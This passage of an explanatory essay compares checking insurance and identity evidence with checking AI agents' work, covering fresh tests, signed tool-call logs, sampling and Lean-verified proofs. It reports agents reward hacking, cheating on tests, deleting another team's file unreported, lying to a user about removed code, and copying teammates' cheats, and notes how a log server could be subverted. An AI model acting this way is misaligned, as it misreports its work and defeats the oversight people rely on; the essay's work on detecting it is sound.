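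Besides the video, the judge had the family's matching account of the dog and medical examinations that found no deep scratches. An honest claimant whose footage is doubted can likewise offer a witness, the original file, or footage from a second camera that somebody else controls. An insurer that rejects footage should say what makes it doubtful, since "it could be AI" is now true of almost any video, real or fake.

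### Claims written with a chatbot

Synthetic text raises a different problem, because a claimant can submit something false without noticing. Suppose the driver with the crushed door writes that another car hit his while it was parked, then asks a chatbot to tidy up his account. The chatbot adds that the other driver was speeding, which sounds reasonable, so the claimant sends the new version.

Insurers and commentators disagree about how to treat such claims. *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (Hughes, 2026) puts some of the responsibility on insurers and technology providers. In *Axa's Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud* (Hughes, 2026), Parr, a claims director at AXA, wants opportunistic fraud to become socially unacceptable. Insurance Times' *How should the industry adapt to AI written insured submissions* describes the errors as "non-deliberate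 misrepresentation" and notes that they affect insurance applications as well as claims.

The two positions are compatible in principle. A claimant who asks a chatbot to make a loss sound bigger intends to deceive, while one who asks it to correct the spelling doesn't. It is harder to judge someone who sends the text without reading it. English law treats a false statement as fraudulent if the person knew it was false or was reckless, meaning they didn't care whether it was true. The driver who skimmed the draft and missed one word was probably careless, but someone who let a chatbot invent a list of damaged possessions and signed it unread might well count as reckless.

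English consumer law already sets a proportionate remedy for careless wrong answers on insurance applications. If the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, it reduces the claim payment to the share of the correct premium that the customer paid. A driver who paid £500 when the right premium was £625 would receive 80% of the £1,800 repair, or £1,440. If the false answer was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can refuse the whole claim.

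Insurers could prevent many of these errors by showing claimants their answers before submission and by asking short factual questions, such as "Was the other car moving?", that leave a chatbot little room to embellish. A polished style is poor evidence of dishonesty, especially from someone writing in a second language, and an insurer that penalised it would mostly penalise people who had sought help with a form.

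### A real loss and a doctored picture

The driver's legal position depends on what the doctored picture was for. It also depends on the country.

| What the driver does | English law, claim on his own policy | Typical US property policy |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI sharpen a photo of £1,800 of real damage | The insurer pays £1,800 | The insurer pays £1,800 |
| Has the car mended first, then passes off an AI picture of the real damage as a photo | The insurer probably still owes £1,800 | The insurer may void the policy if it proves an intentional, material lie |
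| Has AI exaggerate the damage, and claims £2,400 | The insurer can refuse all £2,400 | The insurer may void the policy, but often pays the undisputed £1,800 |

In England, under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer doesn't have to pay a fraudulent claim. It can also recover anything it has already paid on the claim and end the policy from the date of the fraud. Courts apply this to genuine losses that the customer has dishonestly exaggerated, so a driver who adds £600 to a genuine £1,800 loss can lose the £1,800 as well.

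The second row follows from *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling*, a 2016 UK Supreme Court decision. A ship's owners claimed about €3.2 million after its engine room flooded. To speed up the claim, their manager lied to the insurers about a warning alarm. The policy covered the loss whether or not the manager's account was true, and the majority held that the insurers had to pay. A fake photograph of real damage, supporting an accurate bill, looks like the same kind of lie. A court might disagree if the photograph also concealed something that affected cover, such as the date of the collision.

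Injury claims against another person's insurer follow a separate English rule. If the claimant has been fundamentally dishonest, the court must dismiss even the genuine part of the claim unless this would cause substantial injustice. DAC Beachcroft's *Surgeon's fraudulent claim is all sewn up* describes a surgeon who gave false evidence that an accident had damaged his phone. He dropped the whole claim before trial, which the law firm says saved £22,023.53. The firm says fraudsters should expect to lose the genuine parts of their claims too, but no court ruled on that in his case.

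US law varies by state, and the policy's wording matters more. The voiding clause that Debevoise quotes applies only if the misrepresented fact is material. US courts often treat a lie as material if it could have influenced the insurer's investigation, even when the insurer owed the customer the money anyway. The driver in the second row could therefore be worse off in New York than in London.

Proving intent is difficult in both countries. An English insurer has to show that fraud is more likely than not, but when the illustrative detector flags a file, there is only a 27% chance that the file is forged. Even if the insurer were certain that AI had altered the picture, that would not prove the driver meant to deceive, because some phones retouch photographs automatically. The insurer needs other evidence, such as an earlier photograph of the same door or a garage record that contradicts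 the bill.

American insurers have another reason for caution, because a court that decides an insurer denied a valid claim in bad faith may award damages beyond the policy's value. Debevoise says that trying to void a whole policy can escalate a dispute, particularly when some of the loss is real. England has no direct equivalent to these bad-faith damages, but a customer can claim damages for unreasonably late payment or complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

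Forfeiture deters exaggeration far better than striking out the false £600, but it makes mistakes more harmful, since an honest driver wrongly accused by the insurer loses £1,800 and perhaps the policy. Such a harsh penalty is defensible only if insurers require much better proof than a detector's alarm before imposing it.

### Who pays when a bank accepts a forged identity

If a fraudster opens an account in someone else's name, that person never agreed to the contract and shouldn't owe the bank anything. The bank therefore bears the loss on an unpaid loan or overdraft unless it can recover the money from the fraudster. A court can order repayment, as it did in the ABN AMRO case, but the bank recovers only what the offender can pay. The impersonated person may still spend weeks correcting credit records. Temoshok and colleagues require providers to give these victims a way to report the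 fraud and have it investigated.

The law varies more when a fraudster uses the account to receive money from other victims, as in the Dutch helpdesk fraud. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most customers tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. If a victim sends £10,000 to an account that a bank opened on a forged licence, that bank pays about £5,000.

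US federal law protects customers against transfers they didn't authorise, but usually not against those they were tricked into making. The victim often bears the loss, so a US bank that opens an account for an impostor may lose very little. The £2,000 loss per fraudulent account in the earlier example would be lower for such a bank, so fewer checks would seem worth their cost. Britain's split gives the receiving bank a direct financial reason to check who its customers are.

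### Is a face worth collecting?

Unlike a stolen password, a person's face can't be changed after a leak, so EU data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used for identification. Temoshok and colleagues require explicit consent, a published retention period and a documented way to delete the data. They only recommend deletion on request, but a provider that doesn't offer it must publish its reasons. Applicants can reach NIST's second level of assurance without biometrics, for instance by returning a code sent to a validated postal address.

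The face comparison adds less security than the limit of 1 in 10,000 suggests. A compliant system is allowed to accept almost 7% of attempts by impostors using a mask or a screen, and the guidelines set no figure for injected video. In the earlier bank example, one impersonator in ten could get a posted code. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 7% is a permitted maximum and the one in ten is invented, but they suggest that posting a code can be a reasonable alternative. The face check's clearest advantages are that it takes seconds and works for people who have just moved.

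Keeping faces after the comparison is a separate decision. A bank that searched every new selfie against its earlier ones might have connected the 46 ABN AMRO applications, although the man's blending would have made this harder. It would also have to store the faces of all its honest customers. NIST's limit for such searches is one false identification in 1,000. At that rate, the software could wrongly link 100 out of 100,000 honest applicants to somebody else, perhaps a twin. A person must review each match before the provider refuses anyone.

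For most accounts, the bank could make the comparison, keep the result and delete the face data after a short period in which victims can complain. That would preserve most of the protection against a stolen licence. Keeping face data for longer is easier to justify for confirmed frauds than for every customer, but a database of confirmed frauds would not have caught the man in Amsterdam until the bank had identified his first false account.

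## What carries over to people checking the work of AI agents?

A finance manager who gives a month's invoices to an AI agent is in much the same position as an insurer reading a motor claim. An *agent* is software, built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by running programs, searching the web or editing files. When it finishes, it writes a summary, often with a test report, a screenshot or citations, and the manager has to judge from these whether the agent did the work. The agent wrote or chose all of this material, so the material is submitted evidence, just as the driver's three photographs are.

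A clear, detailed report used to be a fair sign of finished work, because an employee who had never opened a set of invoices would have struggled to write two convincing pages about them. A language model can write those pages in seconds whether or not it has done the work. As an invented example, suppose an agent gets 90% of its tasks right, and reports success on all of those and on 80% of the tasks it gets wrong. A report of success then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. It raises the chance that the work is right only from 90% to about 92%, so nearly all of a manager's confidence should come from the agent's track record.

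### How often agents cheat

Some false reports of success come from *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies whatever measures its success without doing the job. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
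|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

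As with document checks, the choice of product matters a lot. But a finance department can't expect exactly these rates, because its tasks may give agents more or fewer chances to take shortcuts than the ones Gray Swan wrote.

In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Someone who checked only the free space would have counted that as a success.

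Asking the agent what it did is a weak check. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took banned shortcuts in security tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that an agent had removed part of a program it was working on and then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

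Nobody knows how often AI agents fake evidence in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which 87 involve faked measurements and 45 involve tampering with tests. The complaints are unverified, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well. Insurers' counts of detected fraud are hard to interpret for the same reason.

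### Testing the work instead of reading about it

Suppose an agent writes a program that converts the dates on suppliers' invoices to a standard format, and reports that it passes all 20 tests supplied with the task. The program might contain only the answers to those tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy.

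The remedy is to run the program on dates the agent has never seen. Like a live request to a bank applicant, this makes prepared answers useless, and it has an advantage over a head turn. The agent finishes the program before the reviewer draws the new inputs, so it can't produce a fake on the spot (provided that the reviewer runs the program somewhere the agent can't reach). If the program is wrong on a share *e* of realistic inputs, the chance that it passes *n* random ones is

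(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

A program that gets 5% of dates wrong has less than a 5% chance of passing 60 fresh tests. A program that gets one date in 1,000 wrong will pass about 94% of the time, so fresh inputs are much better at exposing fakes than at finding rare faults.

Somebody also has to know the right answers to the new tests and keep them away from the agent. NIST found agents that had solved test tasks by getting information they weren't supposed to have. Past work that people have checked is a good source of new tests, as long as it isn't in a folder the agent can open.

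Where a reviewer can't rerun the work, a log can show what the agent actually did. Agents act through *tool calls*, which are requests to other programs, such as "open this file" or "run this query". A separate server can record each call and the reply, and link the entries together with hashes:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash after the previous entry. The server signs the latest hash with a key the agent can't use. If anyone later alters or deletes an earlier entry, recomputing the hashes no longer produces the signed one.

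Signed logs have the same weaknesses as signed photographs. An agent that controls the logging server can get a false entry signed, much as Horshack got his Nikon to sign a picture it hadn't taken. Even a genuine entry shows only which call the agent made and what came back, so if an agent runs the right test on the wrong folder and the test passes, the log will contain a valid record of a pass.

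Even so, logs have exposed a lot of misconduct that agents' own reports would have hidden. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which agents both overstepped their instructions and deceived somebody. No agent in the incidents it describes effectively erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But a person or a program has to read the logs. AISI used a language model to read the full sequence of each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the model may have missed some.

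A log the agent writes itself is just a longer summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who used an agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the shopping cart, and the person believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Looking in the cart is like ringing the garage. A reviewer can also run the database query instead of accepting a screenshot of its result, or get the balance from the bank instead of from the agent's spreadsheet. As with the garage, the reviewer needs to find out who put the answer there. If the agent can edit the database, a matching record may only repeat the agent's mistake.

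Citations are unusual because they include the location of the outside source. A reader can open the link to check whether the article exists, but has to read the passage to check whether it supports the claim.

### Five hundred invoices

Suppose the agent reports that it has reconciled 500 supplier invoices, meaning that it compared each one with a purchase order and a bank payment. It says that 488 match and 12 don't, and attaches a tidy spreadsheet. (The results that follow are invented.)

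The manager starts with records that the agent can't edit. The accounting system lists 503 invoices for the month, so the agent missed three. The signed log shows that the agent opened only 460 files, so it can't have reconciled the other 40, whether or not they match. These two checks take minutes and cover every invoice. The manager sends the 43 back, and the corrected spreadsheet has 485 matches and 18 problems.

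Next, the manager asks the agent to list the purchase order number and bank transaction number for every match. A short program can then look up both records, compare the supplier, amount and date, and check that no payment appears twice. The agent may have spent hours working through misspelt names and partial payments to find the right pairs, but the program can check a proposed pair in a fraction of a second.

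The program can't detect when the agent has misread a scanned invoice, so a person redoes 60 of the 485 matches, chosen at random after the agent has finished. If all 60 are right, the manager can be 95% confident that fewer than 23 of the 485 are wrong. At three minutes per match, checking the sample takes three hours, while checking the whole month would take about 25. To be equally confident that no more than five matches are wrong, the person would have to redo about 190, so it is usually better to check every large invoice and sample the small ones.

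Before the next month's run, the manager could also plant 20 faulty invoices, some with altered amounts and some duplicated, in a copy of the accounts. If the agent flags 18, its true catch rate for faults like these is probably between 68% and 99%.

None of these checks shows that the supplier delivered the goods. An invoice, a purchase order and a payment for forty chairs can all match even if the chairs never arrived, and only someone at the warehouse can confirm whether they did.

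### Proofs that a computer can check

The paired record numbers are strong evidence because nobody has to trust the agent that supplied them. Mathematics goes much further. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

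1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

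No person could read 17 million lines in a day, but Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker got through the full proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them without Claude Code, so mathematicians don't have to rely on the agent's report.

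This is the closest any example here comes to soundness. A false proof will fail whether it comes from an AI, a genius or a fraudster, as long as the checkers work. But they don't always work, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, mentions a bug that affected Lean's own checker. It is therefore worth using several checkers by different authors, just as a bank shouldn't run every check through one phone.

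People still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Xena shows how easily this can go wrong, using Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's version looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

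Nobody can prove that version, so people would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a statement began "for positive numbers whose sum is zero", Lean would accept a proof of almost any conclusion about them, because no such numbers exist.

A proof can also be valid but establish less than readers assume. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, Xena estimates that around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One paper announces a general solution to a problem open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is a corollary from the same paper. A reader who saw only that the proof "compiles in Lean" could easily think the code proves the general solution.

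Checking the statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because it was already in a library that experts maintain. Like the garage's number in the insurer's own files, it didn't come from the party being checked.

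Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different objection in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles, so a proof that compiles doesn't show that the written one was right. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that its Lean version doesn't correspond to the written one. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it is little evidence of how often translations go wrong in practice. A mathematician who only needs the formal theorem can ignore the mismatch, but one who reuses a step from the written proof has to check that step separately.

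Evidence this strong isn't available for most office work. A legal memo can cite real cases and still misjudge how a court would apply them. Even simple searches are only partly checkable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to have an agent find *all* the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. A reviewer can confirm each listed recipe by opening it, but can't tell from the list whether any are missing. Five of the ten attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetiser section. A reviewer can catch that only by searching the site again or getting a full index from another source, as the manager did by counting invoices in the accounting system.

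### What people notice

The recipe task came from the first of three small studies, each with 12 participants. Employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent that showed them its plan, each action and regular screenshots. They also ordered the pizza and calculated how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Among attempts that didn't hit time limits or technical faults, the person and agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine and the aquarium calculation wrong in ten of twelve.

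In the second study, people used three kinds of summary to judge answers the agent had already produced. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the process looked reasonable. They did best with a summary based on the task's requirements. The researchers built a new interface that set out those requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people using it found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study had 12 participants, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but the clearer report seems to have made wrong answers more persuasive.

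In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had each of 36 participants do Python tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a hidden defect, and sometimes visibly failed its tests. People readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, or found evidence of it and misread it. A claims handler who relaxes when a forgery detector flags nothing makes a similar mistake.

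In earlier interviews by the same team, users said they checked less after an agent had done well a few times. That is sensible if the tasks stay the same, since a good record is evidence of reliability. But users who resume checking only when something breaks will miss defects that cause no visible failure.

These experiments may not reflect ordinary work very well. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial tasks. Employees who know their company's accounts might notice a strange total that a volunteer would miss, though they have less time and no researcher watching. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people should supervise agents while they work. The experiments support this conclusion for reviewers who just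 read the output. It is less convincing for reviewers who test the output against other records, since the manager found 43 unreconciled invoices without watching the agent.

### Where the comparison with fraud breaks down

Measured error rates are more useful for agents than for fraud, because an agent that misreads a date isn't looking for the weakest check as a fraudster would. The error rate on last month's invoices is a reasonable guide to next month's as long as the tasks and the model stay the same. A supplier can change the model overnight, so the manager should repeat the planted test after every update. However, developers train agents by rewarding results, so an agent can learn to exploit a gap in a check even if nobody meant it to, which is known as reward hacking. It is therefore safer to assume that the agent may get round any check it can see, and to keep the fresh inputs and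 the choice of audits hidden from it.

The manager rarely has to decide whether an agent meant to deceive. OpenAI says its agent's behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. An insurer needs proof of dishonesty before it can refuse a driver's entire claim. But an invoice the agent never opened hasn't been reconciled, whatever the reason, and the manager can send it back.

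Rejecting good work also does much less harm. If an insurer wrongly refuses the driver with the crushed door, he loses £1,800. When a manager rejects an agent's correct spreadsheet, the agent loses nothing, and the company pays for another run and waits a little longer. Reviewers of agents can therefore act on evidence that would be far too weak to use against a person. A £2 second run that would prevent a £40 mistake is worth making whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%.

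Because rerunning an agent is cheap, people can also have it do the work twice and compare the results. Suppose each run gets 4% of the 500 invoices wrong. If the errors are independent, both runs will get the same invoice wrong about 0.16% of the time, or less than one invoice on average. Now suppose that 3% of the invoices have a layout that the model always misreads in the same way. Both runs will then give the same wrong answer for those 15 invoices, so comparing the runs won't reveal the errors.

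This is a common-cause failure, and a reviewing agent built on the same model is exposed to it too. Even a different model may not help much, since the four models in Tan and colleagues' photograph experiment tended to miss the same fakes. A reviewer that sees the first agent's notes may also copy its reasoning, including the error.

In Vaid's experiments, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed cheated too, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Auditors who find one cheat should therefore check every agent that could see it, much as an insurer that finds one fraudulent claim investigates the rest of the ring. They should also remove the rejected work from the shared record, because labelling it "rejected" doesn't stop other agents from copying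 it.

People can supply some of the independence that another copy of the model lacks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who caught mistakes when a person and several AI agents ran three real laboratory experiments. Of the mistakes that one team member caught in another's work, the person caught 18%, 8% and 18% in the three experiments, and the lead agent caught 18%, 25% and 22%. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. A company that can spare one employee for a few hours should probably have that person look for implausible totals and unfamiliar suppliers, and have software check the log.
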